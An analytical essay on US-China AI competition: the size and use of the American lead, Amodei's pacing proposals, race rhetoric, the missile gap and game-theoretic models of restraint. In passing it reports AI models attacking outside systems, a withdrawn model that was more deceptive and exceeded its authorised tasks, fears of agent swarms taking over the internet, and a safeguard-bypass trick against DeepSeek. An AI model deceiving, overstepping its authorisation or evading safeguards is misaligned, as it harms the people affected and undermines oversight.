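Anthropic argued in May that the United States could have a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it tightened chip controls and stopped distillation. In the paper's good scenario, China can't match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use that time to set the rules for AI and to secure their networks before Chinese hackers have comparable tools. The lead also gives Washington more leverage in negotiations with Beijing.

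Anthropic worries that in a close race, American companies would feel more pressure to release models without careful testing and governments would be more reluctant to regulate. As evidence that Chinese developers take fewer precautions, Anthropic notes that only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of last year. CAISI found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models.

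These figures are a reason to want American companies ahead. They don't show that those companies are less careful in a close race or would be more careful with a bigger lead. The paper also doesn't promise that anyone would slow down. In its good scenario, the American lead is still growing in 2028, so the United States hasn't yet given up any of it for safety.

#### September: slow down, up to the size of the lead

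Four months later, Anthropic's chief executive did call for slowing down. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gives two reasons: AI had been speeding up AI research since roughly the summer, and OpenAI's models had attacked outside systems in the Hugging Face incident. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned group of AI agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

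Under his three-step plan, outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian states. He thinks "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if companies used the time for alignment research. He saw little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. If he is right, a month of lead is more useful late in the race than early on.

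According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, because slowing down more could let those projects pull ahead. He thinks the Chinese projects would run alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent. Even if they avoided those risks, he says, they could dominate democracies militarily.

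The year or two that Amodei wants is the same length as the 12 to 24 month lead that Anthropic proposed in May. If China continued at the old American speed, the United States would need a lead of that size and would have to use all of it. Most estimates from 2026 put the actual lead at four to eight months, which would give the United States that much time, or perhaps twice as much if China depends heavily on copying. So the lead in September was probably too short for the September plan.

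Amodei proposes widening the lead. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, he urged democracies to keep it "as large as possible" by denying China advanced chips and cracking down on smuggling and distillation. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that he expects such measures to widen the lead over three to five years. But he fears the swarm of agents within 6 to 12 months, so much of the extra lead might come after he most wants to use it.

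The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that the essay calls for the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. Both are possible if chip controls slow China by more than pacing slows the United States, but that is a lot to expect of chip controls. If American companies halved their speed, Chinese companies would have to fall below half of the old American speed for the lead to grow.

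#### November: enough of a lead for some precautions

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) rejects stopping or pausing AI development, partly to keep authoritarian states from building AI first. It still argues for slowing down and proposes a law that would include speed limits on recursive self-improvement. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) summarises its answer on China as saying that there are other ways to restrain China, that worries about China have to be balanced against the need to be safe, and that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. The lead was treated in September as a limit on how far companies could slow down, and by November it was also a reason to think they could start slowing down.

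Anthropic started by delaying pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei, who calls this delay very substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is 12 to 23 percent of a 6-to-12-month lead. But if OpenAI and Google carry on as before, the delay would mostly set Anthropic back relative to other American companies, and the American lead over China may not shrink at all.

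Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help develop more capable ones, and it wants Congress to make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. If companies trained two such models a year and made no other progress while they waited, the longer wait would delay them by four to six months a year. A six-month lead would then last 12 to 18 months against a rival that didn't wait. The actual delay would be shorter, since other research would continue.

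### Why the lead might stay unspent

A country that wants the largest possible lead can never spend any of it on safety, because every month spent makes the lead smaller. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks as saying that the United States is only six to nine months ahead of China, so "every month counts". Trump has also treated a lead of about a year as a reason to keep going.

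Caution about spending a lead can be justified. With the same four-month standard deviation as before, a government that wants to be 95 percent sure of staying ahead has to keep about six and a half months in reserve. It can't spend any of a six-month lead, but it can spend more than five months of a 12-month lead and more than 17 months of a 24-month one. This is a reasonable argument for Anthropic's target, as long as the government says beforehand how large its reserve is. Otherwise, it can always raise the target when it gets there.

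Competition at home is a more immediate obstacle. The United States may have a six-month lead to use, but no single American company is that far ahead of the next. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Leicht warns that if even one major developer refused to join a slowdown, almost as much risk would remain. The companies also haven't agreed on what each would limit, which could be the capabilities of its models, its use of compute, or the share of its resources that goes into developing new models.

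An agreement might also need the government's help, since some people argue that the president could use antitrust law against it. Without an agreement, each company has to work as fast as it can to keep its place, and the companies spend the months that the country could have used for safety competing with each other. The models they release also give Chinese developers more to copy.

Others object that slowing down would help China. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that there are two ways to win, owning the open-weight model that everyone else builds on or reaching superintelligence first, and that Amodei's plan threatens both. The argument about superintelligence overlooks Amodei's limit on the slowdown, which would end it before China overtook the US, provided somebody measured the lead correctly.

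Leavy has a stronger case on open-weight models. Amodei wants an owner who can withdraw a model if something goes wrong, and nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. China's Qwen models had three billion downloads in six months. An American plan that discouraged open-weight models could reduce the United States' influence abroad even if its best models kept the same lead.

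#### Ding's objections

In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies diffusion, lists seven assumptions in Anthropic's May paper that he considers unfounded. One is that transformative AI will arrive by 2028. In January 2025, Amodei expected it in 2026 or 2027, and Ding has been hearing since 2017 that AGI is two years away.

Anthropic also says an army could deploy a new AI capability within weeks, but Ding found that electricity changed armed forces over decades, mainly through communications, transport and logistics. He also disputes the idea that China would make better use of equally good AI, pointing out that Chinese businesses have adopted cloud computing at half the American rate.

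If Ding is right about timing, the United States can spend its lead much more freely, because a six-month delay matters little if AI takes ten years or more to affect the balance of power. But his answer to the possibility that AI will speed up its own development is weak. He describes an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers had AI write all the code for a product and, for a time, spent every Friday cleaning up after it. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR has since estimated that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers think AI's own help is a large part of the reason. This is better evidence than the Friday clean-ups, though it concerns AI's development rather than its spread through armies and economies.

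Ding also doubts that a large American lead would make AI safer, and cites Armstrong and colleagues. But the passage he quotes is about adding teams to a race, not the size of the lead. Their formula supports Anthropic on lead size, since the winner's safety rises with the gap between teams until the gap equals their enmity. *Safety Not Guaranteed* would have supported his doubt better, because in that paper a larger lead can drive a hostile follower to gamble. He is right that the May paper assumes its conclusion on this point, as it gives no evidence that companies with bigger leads take more care.

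Bauschard makes a similar complaint about the September essay. He agrees that the United States can't stop while China continues, but says Amodei never explains how large a Chinese lead would have to be, or how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when somebody would still have to build the drones. Bauschard also accuses Amodei of assuming that AI will stay obedient once China has it. That is unfair, because the passage he quotes covers both the possibility that Chinese projects lose control and the possibility that they don't.

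### What companies have done with their leads

In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

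OpenAI gave up a finished model for safety reasons while in a close race, which counts against the idea that only a company with a comfortable lead can do this. But the sacrifice was fairly small, since a successor was on sale about a month after the planned date. OpenAI also had a commercial reason not to sell an agent that wouldn't stick to its tasks. Nothing in these reports suggests that it first worked out how many months of its lead over China it could spare.

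Anthropic may have given up more. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and probably lost a significant part of a several-month lead. This is the clearest case of a company spending a lead on safety, but the estimate of how much of the lead it lost is Amodei's own.

Tech Trenches is sceptical of Anthropic's six-week delay because outsiders never saw the original schedule and can't check the new one. Anthropic had already told investors in October that it was putting off pretraining for more than a month to protect its weights from theft. The blog accepts that the schedule probably changed, since false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, but notes that Anthropic kept releasing products, including Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Embedded evaluators could check future delays, and Anthropic has begun working with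 some. Better security would make it harder for China to steal the next model, so part of the delay protects the lead instead of spending it.

The companies' written policies are less encouraging. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows it to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which the company has since revised, had a similar clause that applied if a rival passed a danger threshold first, or was about to. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small.

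These clauses make a careful company's standards depend on a careless rival's conduct, but only if the rival reaches a dangerous capability first. A company that reaches every dangerous capability before its rivals has no grounds for using OpenAI's clause. A lead can therefore keep existing safeguards in place even if its holder never slows down. This benefit is smaller than that of a year of alignment research, but it doesn't depend on anyone deciding that the lead is big enough.

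A company with a lead has to decide to slow down, and somebody inside it has to argue for that decision. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (8 October 2026), the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio urged staff who put safety first to quit. If they do, the companies will lose some of the people most likely to push for spending a lead on safety, but many of those who stay will help build the systems that worry them. The case for staying depends on how often they win these arguments. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a failed alignment test can stop a release when that sets the company back about a month.

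## How talk of a race affects policy and safety

A government that believes its rival is racing will be reluctant to give up any of its lead for safety. Several researchers think the American belief that China is racing is partly mistaken, and that acting on it could make it true.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) was the first careful statement of the worry that talk of an AI race could itself be dangerous. They wrote it in November 2017, a few months after China published a national AI plan, and assessed the risks of both the race narrative and an actual race. These risks include corner-cutting on safety and governance and a greater chance of conflict. They also looked for other ways to describe AI development that might encourage collaboration.

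The argument has four steps:

1. One government decides that the other is sprinting towards an AI that will settle the contest.
2. It spends more on AI, restricts the other's access to chips and avoids rules that might slow its own companies.
3. The other government takes this as an attempt to hold it down, and responds in kind.
4. In both countries, anyone who proposes a safety rule now has to explain why it won't help the enemy.

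Suppose each government will race if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to be racing. The United States wrongly puts the chance that China is racing at 60 percent, so it starts to race. China had put the chance that the United States was racing at 30 percent, but now it sees American chip controls and a plan to win. It raises its estimate to 80 percent and starts racing too. An American official who then looks at China will conclude that the United States was right to think China was racing.

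Talk of a race can't always start one. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's expectations about its rival determine what it does only when the hazard is moderate. Talk also can't start a race if the other side doesn't have the chips to compete.

Ó hÉigeartaigh later took a stronger line in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he calls the story of a US-China race for global dominance largely a fiction, because a race "needs at least two competitors trying to win" and the strong version of the story comes almost entirely from the West. He argues that the actual race to AGI is mostly between American companies. Rendall and colleagues agree that China doesn't obviously behave as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first, but they warn that it may feel compelled to try if the race narrative takes hold.

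### From China's 2017 plan to Kimi K3

Each country can point to something the other did that alarmed it. In 2016 a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. The Belfer Center's essay from around 2019, *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?*, calls this China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957. Xi Jinping set targets for AI, and in 2017 the State Council published a plan for China to become a world leader in it by 2030.

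Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing an AI race to that plan. The Belfer Center essay warned that China was already a full peer and was on course to overtake the United States in applying AI within a decade. Much of its evidence concerned mobile payments, facial recognition and drones. Chinese firms were strong in those fields, but that turned out to be a poor guide to who would build the best language models. The essay also said that the United States would have the advantage if progress came from breakthroughs.

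As early as 2019, *Killer Apps*, a report from the American security think tank CNAS, argued that the "AI arms race" narrative was wrong about the risks and created new ones. The US government mostly adopted the race framing anyway. In 2021, a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, and in October 2022 the Biden administration imposed broad controls on chip exports to China. In 2024, according to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI.

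DeepSeek's R1 came out in January 2025, on Trump's first day back in office. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI the same day. David Sacks said R1 showed that Trump had been right to do so, though R1 is unlikely to have been the reason for a decision made the day it came out. Within days, the Democratic leader in the Senate repeated the phrase "Sputnik moment", this time about America. That July, the White House published its AI Action Plan with "Winning the Race" on the cover, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025).

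Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, compared how officials and the public in the United States and China talked about DeepSeek. Their best example is the H800, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with American export controls and that DeepSeek used to train R1. American officials saw this as a gap in the controls and a reason to tighten them. Chinese state media saw it as proof that the controls had failed and that sanctions only push Chinese firms to innovate on their own.

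The facts were unlikely to change either side's view. If DeepSeek had failed, American officials could have said that the controls were working, and Chinese officials could have said that China needed its own chips. Liu and Widder describe a cycle in which people use claims about a race to justify spending and restrictions, then cite those measures as proof of the race. Engineers on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, were more measured than the state media. They cheered R1 but pointed out that DeepSeek still depended on Nvidia's software.

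According to Liu and Widder, people in Washington and Silicon Valley asked again who was winning the AI race when Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026. Within weeks, British and American government tests provided a partial answer, since K3 did much worse than the best American models at attacking software.

### What companies used the argument for

Transformer's article draws on research by its author, Ó hÉigeartaigh and two others into how technology companies have used the race with China. The companies and their allies wanted very different things:

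| Who | What they wanted | How it would help against China |
|---|---|---|
| A campaign site funded by the investors Andreessen Horowitz, 2024 | Defeat of SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests before release | The bill would "let China take the lead on AI" |
| American Edge Project, a group funded by Meta, 2025 | No patchwork of state AI laws | Such laws would let China surge ahead |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Looser copyright rules for training data, among much else | American AI would prevail over the Communist Party's |
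| Scale AI, a military contractor | Faster military use of AI and a bigger Pentagon AI budget | China was spending three times as much on AI |
| Anthropic | Tighter controls on chip exports | China could otherwise overtake the United States |
| Nvidia | Looser controls on chip exports | America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world" |

OpenAI's submission to the White House on the Action Plan mentions China more than 30 times and invokes it in every proposal. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) found similar arguments from Google, which asked the federal government to override state laws on frontier models. These arguments rest on what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the idea that a country should win first and deal with safety afterwards.

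People can use the race argument against rules that China has and against rules that it might not adopt. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, quotes the head of an AI company who warned senators against adopting regulations that China had put in place. Sacks later complained that Biden's order had burdened American companies "without asking whether China would do the same".

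#### Motive

Each company's request also suited its business, since Nvidia sells chips and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers that need them. That is a good reason to check their claims, but it doesn't prove that anyone was insincere, because people whose beliefs match their interests would say the same things. Transformer accepts that some advocates are true believers.

According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of public dollars to match it. One official later concluded that the claim was just a sales pitch. This is the closest thing to direct evidence of motive, but it is only one person's judgement about what one company said nine years ago.

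A purely cynical explanation also doesn't easily account for later events. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supported a coordinated slowdown, while Trump refused one because of the contest with China. Even if Silicon Valley persuaded Washington that it was in a race, Washington kept that view after some of the people who had promoted it had second thoughts.

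Transformer also has interests here, which it discloses. Its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded two of the research groups that, in Transformer's view, shaped Biden's policy towards China.

#### Effect

It is harder to show that the argument worked. Companies that invoked China won large Pentagon contracts, including a $249 million deal for Scale AI and contracts worth up to $10 billion for Palantir, which makes software for armed forces. The Pentagon's request for AI spending also rose, from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. But ChatGPT came out in the middle of that period, and armies would probably have bought more AI anyway.

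The record on regulation is mixed. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047, but he said he objected to it because it singled out the largest models whether or not people used them for anything risky. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder safety law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Supporters warned that America would otherwise lose to China, but Congress didn't enact the ban.

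The clearest case of race talk affecting policy is an executive order that Trump postponed on 21 May 2026, hours before the signing ceremony. The order would have set up voluntary government reviews of new frontier models. Trump said he wanted to avoid anything that would "get in the way of that lead" (Freifeld, Godoy and colleagues, 2026, *Trump delays AI order over concerns about China race*). The draft asked companies to hand over their models between 14 and 90 days before release (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing*). By 2 June he had signed a version that asks for up to 30 days (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*).

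So fear of losing the lead may have caused a delay of less than two weeks and the loss of up to 60 days of testing per model. It may not have been the only reason, since Freifeld and colleagues report that industry advocates were worried about profits. Trump's reason was also weak even if protecting the lead matters, because reviewing a finished model postpones its sale but doesn't stop the company from building the next one, and any company could have declined to take part.

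In CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*, a former official said the administration's early rhetoric had limited its options. It had taken office opposed to "guardrails" and now had no better word for the testing it wanted. This is one anonymous person's view, but it shows how a slogan can hinder a policy that the people using it have come to favour.

### The missile gap

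The United States has raced to overcome an imaginary lead before. In the late 1950s, American politicians spoke of a "missile gap", meaning that the Soviet Union was ahead, or soon would be, in intercontinental missiles.

| | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
|---|---|
| American intelligence estimate of August 1958, for 1960 | 100 |
| Same estimate, for 1961 or 1962 | 500 |
| American intelligence estimate of September 1961, for that time | 10–25 launchers |
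| Actual number in 1961 | 4 |

The 1958 figure for 1961 was 125 times too high. There was a gap, but it was in America's favour.

The 1958 estimate described the missiles Soviet industry could build. Soviet leaders chose not to build them because their first missile was slow to fuel and awkward to use, and they preferred to wait for a better one. They still boasted about their missiles. American politicians presented the estimate of what the Soviets could build as a prediction of what they would build, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the supposed missile gap in 1960.

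Satellite photographs showed in 1961 that Americans had overestimated the Soviet missile force, but the American build-up continued. By the late 1960s the United States had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles, and the Soviet Union passed that number soon afterwards. By then, the race that Americans had feared in 1958 was real. It is uncertain how much the false estimate contributed, because the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 gave Soviet leaders a separate reason to build.

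The comparison with AI is useful mainly for the difference between what a rival could do and what it will do. Americans don't generally claim that China has better models, and anyone can test the Chinese models that are for sale. If Americans are making a similar mistake, it is about what China intends to do with its chips and engineers. A mistake about intentions is harder to correct than one about launch pads, which satellites can photograph. China's leaders have also behaved differently from the Soviet ones. They haven't boasted of being about to reach AGI, although a government that was racing in secret wouldn't boast either.

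### Whether China is racing to AGI

China's published plans seem to focus more on using AI widely than on racing to AGI. The AI Plus plan is about putting AI to use. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", which the publication Transformer takes as a sign that the government hasn't committed to any one approach. China's economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The Chinese term for AGI is also closer to "general-purpose AI", so an official who uses it may have wide application in mind.

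China's actions are better evidence than its publications. Transformer says the Chinese government has made no concerted move to gather chips into one place, which a state-led sprint would require. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu (now called Z.ai) and Alibaba say they want AGI, but they have far less money to pursue it than US companies do. Zhipu raised about $2 billion through its funding rounds and stock market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. Rendall and colleagues add that neither China nor the US shows the level of secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race.

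Other evidence suggests that China treats AI as a strategic priority. In 2018 Xi told the Politburo, the Party's top leadership, that China should occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies, and in 2025 he called AI a strategic technology and urged officials to master advanced chips. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites the state-owned Bank of China's announcement of a trillion-yuan investment and a report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons.

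Abiri concludes that Party leaders see AI as a zero-sum contest for national survival, but Xi's words are milder. In the 2025 speech he also warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges". Gold's *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (September 2026) contrasts Xi's position with Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is".

The newest evidence is *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay published in November 2026 by Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal. The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

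The essay is about danger and governance, so it is better evidence of caution than of racing. It also fits poorly with the view that Chinese officials think of AI as another kind of electricity, since electricity has no prospect of an intelligence explosion. Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that the Chinese Communist Party would wake up to AGI. Some of it apparently has, and a government that takes superintelligence seriously could decide either to prevent it or to build it first.

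China's restraint may also come from necessity. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on scale and AGI wouldn't make sense for Chinese laboratories, which have fewer advanced chips and less capital. Supporters of export controls can therefore argue that China isn't racing because the controls work, while critics can argue that China never meant to race and that the controls are giving it a reason to. The controls were already in place when ChatGPT came out, so nobody has seen what China would do in the present boom with all the chips it wanted.

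China is clearly competing hard in AI, and its government is paying for part of the effort. The public evidence doesn't show that its leaders are racing to AGI, but it is much too limited to rule that out.

### The cost to safety, and the replies

In July 2023 China issued regulations for generative AI that dropped two demands from an earlier draft, one for a blanket licence before launch and one for an unrealistic standard of accuracy. Abiri sees this as a Chinese version of the Regulation Sacrifice, but admits that the evidence is circumstantial because the government deliberates in private. The government may simply have wanted an AI industry. It also kept its security assessments and strict content rules.

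The most direct evidence for the third and fourth steps of the argument is an anecdote. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its Action Plan. The plan's first line says the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who argue for safety guardrails.

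American advocates of cooperation have had similar trouble. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists at a panel on AI in 2026, the head of the American Edge Project said that lawmakers like him were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. The American and Chinese governments still set up an official channel on AI a few months later, so talk of a race hasn't made dialogue impossible.

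Defenders of the race framing can reply that the rivalry is real whatever people call it. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes a broad national effort in China, supported by state-backed industrial policy. The Belfer Center essay points out that both countries' militaries adopt and adapt what private companies develop, so a better Chinese model could end up in a Chinese weapon. The American government would also be taking a risk if it ignored this for fear of provoking a race.

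Rivalry can also build support for safety measures. The Trump administration came into office dismissive of AI safety and changed its mind about testing largely because Anthropic's Mythos raised fears of cyberattacks on banks, hospitals and government systems. The draft of the May order would have had the National Security Agency run classified evaluations of frontier models. Anthropic had made a similar request in 2025, when it cited competition with China in urging the government to build the capacity to assess powerful AI systems quickly. Rivalry does more to encourage work on dangers that resemble an enemy attack than on alignment, where the threat comes from a country's own AI system.

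Companies may also compete on safety, because customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions. OpenAI had this commercial reason to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. But customers have little reason to pay extra to protect strangers from a catastrophe, so such competition probably produces obedient products more reliably than it produces research on rare disasters.

Nobody seems to have measured how much safety spending the talk of a race has displaced. Rendall and colleagues say a race would probably take time and resources away from safety research, but they give no spending figures, and neither do Abiri or Transformer. Researchers have instead measured what people said and bought, by counting mentions of China, sorting the themes of Senate hearings and tracing contracts.

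One documented cut had a different cause, a general reduction in government staff. Rendall and colleagues report that in early 2025 the American government set out to dismiss all its employees on probation, who included most of the federal staff working on AI and some who worked on its safety.

To measure the effect properly, researchers would need monthly figures for each company's safety staff, safety compute and testing time, so they could look for changes after an event that suddenly increased talk about China. The release of R1 would be a bad choice because Trump revoked Biden's order the same day, and the two effects would be hard to separate. The release of Kimi K3 would be better, if the companies were willing to publish their figures for the summer of 2026.

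## When rivals can choose restraint

Talk of a race does the most harm when both governments would hold back if each trusted the other to do the same. Game theorists call that situation a *stag hunt*, after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a hare alone. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each government does better by racing, whatever the other does, so trust gives neither a reason to hold back.

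### Two payoff tables

Suppose countries A and B are level in AI, and each can race or hold back. Each gets 60 points if both hold back and 50 if both race. If only one races, it gets 90 and the other gets 10. But if either country races, there is some chance of a disaster, in which case both get nothing instead.

With a 10 percent chance of disaster, the expected payoffs (A's first, then B's) form a prisoner's dilemma:

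| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 60, 60 | 9, 81 |
| A races | 81, 9 | 45, 45 |

If B holds back, A gets 81 by racing and 60 by holding back. If B races, A gets 45 by racing and 9 by holding back. A does better by racing in both cases, so it races. B reasons the same way, and each gets 45 when it could have had 60 if both had held back.

With a 40 percent chance of disaster, the same game is a stag hunt:

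| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 60, 60 | 6, 54 |
| A races | 54, 6 | 30, 30 |

Now A prefers to hold back if B does, since holding back gives it 60 and racing gives it 54. It still prefers to race if B races, so it should hold back only if it thinks B is more than 80 percent likely to hold back. The game changes from one kind to the other at a risk of one third. Fudenberg and Koh's model has a similar middle region, where either racing or pacing can last.

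The example assumes that one racer creates as much danger as two, so racing is always the best response to a rival that races. If a second racer added enough danger, A might hold back even while its rival raced.

#### Verification

Suppose inspectors have a 90 percent chance of detecting a country that races in secret, early enough for the other to start racing and catch up. At a 10 percent risk of disaster, a country that cheats gets 45 if caught and 81 if not, for an average of 48.6. That is less than the 60 it would get by keeping its word. Inspections also protect the honest country, which now gets an average of 41.4 instead of 9 when its rival cheats.

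| Risk of disaster | Chance of catching a cheat | What a cheat gains or loses | Trust A needs before it holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | Gains 21 | No amount is enough |
| 40% | None | Loses 6 | 80% |
| 10% | 90% | Loses 11.4 | 24% |
| 40% | 90% | Loses 27.6 | 8% |

Verification therefore lets a country take a chance on a rival it mostly distrusts, as well as catching cheats. It doesn't have to be perfect, since at a 10 percent risk a country can expect to lose by cheating whenever the chance of detection is above 58 percent.

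#### A large lead

Now suppose A is far ahead and would get 80 of the 100 points if both raced, leaving B with 20. At a 10 percent risk, racing is worth 72 to A and 18 to B. A deal that let B catch up would give each 60, so B would gain 42 points and A would lose 12. A would accept this deal only if the risk were above 25 percent.

A deal that kept A in front could still suit both. Holding back produces 120 points in total, so A might take 85 and B 35. But a deal can fail if they disagree about who would win. Suppose A expects 85 of the 100 points from a race, while B is confident of catching up and expects 50. At a 10 percent risk, A won't accept less than 76.5 and B won't accept less than 45. Those minimums add up to 121.5 points, more than the 120 available. At a 40 percent risk, the minimums fall to 51 and 30, which leaves 39 points to bargain over.

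These examples allow only two choices, but a real government can cheat a little. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of its latest scenario argues that each country can always gain some power by building AI slightly beyond the agreed limit. Greater fear of AI would only lead countries to set a lower limit, which each would still want to exceed. The reply was that countries sometimes keep commitments even when they would gain by breaking them. That is true, but the objection is a good reason to rely more on inspection than on shared fear.

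### Strength or parity

On 14 May 2026, during Trump's summit with Xi in Beijing, Scott Bessent told CNBC that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails for AI because the United States was ahead. He doubted the talks would happen if China were leading (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). He described the Chinese as "substantially behind us" (The Sun Daily, 2026, *US and China discuss AI guardrails in Beijing talks*).

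In its paper on American leadership, published the same day, Anthropic similarly claimed that engagement with China on safety is most likely to succeed when the United States has a large advantage.

The opposite view is that a state won't sign an agreement that fixes it in second place. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a deal preserving a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing like containment rather than arms control. On this view, serious limits have to wait until the two sides are roughly level.

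#### What happened with nuclear weapons

The United States and the Soviet Union tried to agree on nuclear weapons when one side was far ahead and again when they were nearly level.

| Attempt | Balance at the time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | American monopoly | The Soviet Union refused international control of atomic energy on American terms |
| Hotline and partial test ban, 1963 | United States far ahead in long-range missiles | Both agreed to a direct line and to stop testing above ground |
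| SALT I, 1972 | Roughly level | Both froze their missile launchers and limited missile defences |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Level overall, Soviet Union ahead in this class | Both destroyed all their ground-launched missiles of intermediate range |

The Baruch Plan is the best evidence for the parity view. The United States offered to give up its bombs, but only after an international authority had taken control of everyone's atomic materials. The Soviet Union would have had to stop its programme while the Americans still had the bombs and the knowledge of how to make them. The Soviets demanded that the United States destroy its bombs first, and the talks failed.

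The 1963 agreements fit Bessent's view better, since the United States was well ahead and the Soviet Union signed. But neither agreement limited how many weapons each side could build. The two sides limited missiles in 1972, when their different strengths roughly balanced. The 1972 freeze left the Soviet Union with more land-based launchers (1,618 to 1,054), while the United States had more warheads and bombers.

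Strength still mattered in negotiations. American work on missile defence gave Moscow a reason to accept limits on such defences in 1972. In 1983 the United States began placing new missiles in Europe to match Soviet ones, and the Soviet Union walked out of the talks. Four years later it agreed to destroy about 1,800 missiles, while the United States would destroy about 850. These cases support building something to trade it away, which is different from building a lead to keep it.

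The 1972 agreement did leave out one American lead. The United States had learned to put several warheads on one missile, each with its own target, and the Soviet Union had not. American negotiators didn't press for a workable ban, and within a few years the Soviet Union had the same technology on bigger missiles that could carry more warheads. Henry Kissinger, who ran the American side of the talks, later said he wished he had thought harder about what a world with such missiles would be like. A temporary lead can be most valuable as a bargaining chip just before the rival catches up.

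Judging by only a handful of cases, countries seem able to agree on hotlines and narrow rules even when one has a large lead, but they seem to need something closer to parity before they limit their main weapons. AI differs from nuclear weapons in one way that should make restraint easier. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, points out in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that a country's own bombs are very unlikely to turn on it, whereas its own AI systems might. An American president therefore has a reason to slow down that doesn't depend on China.

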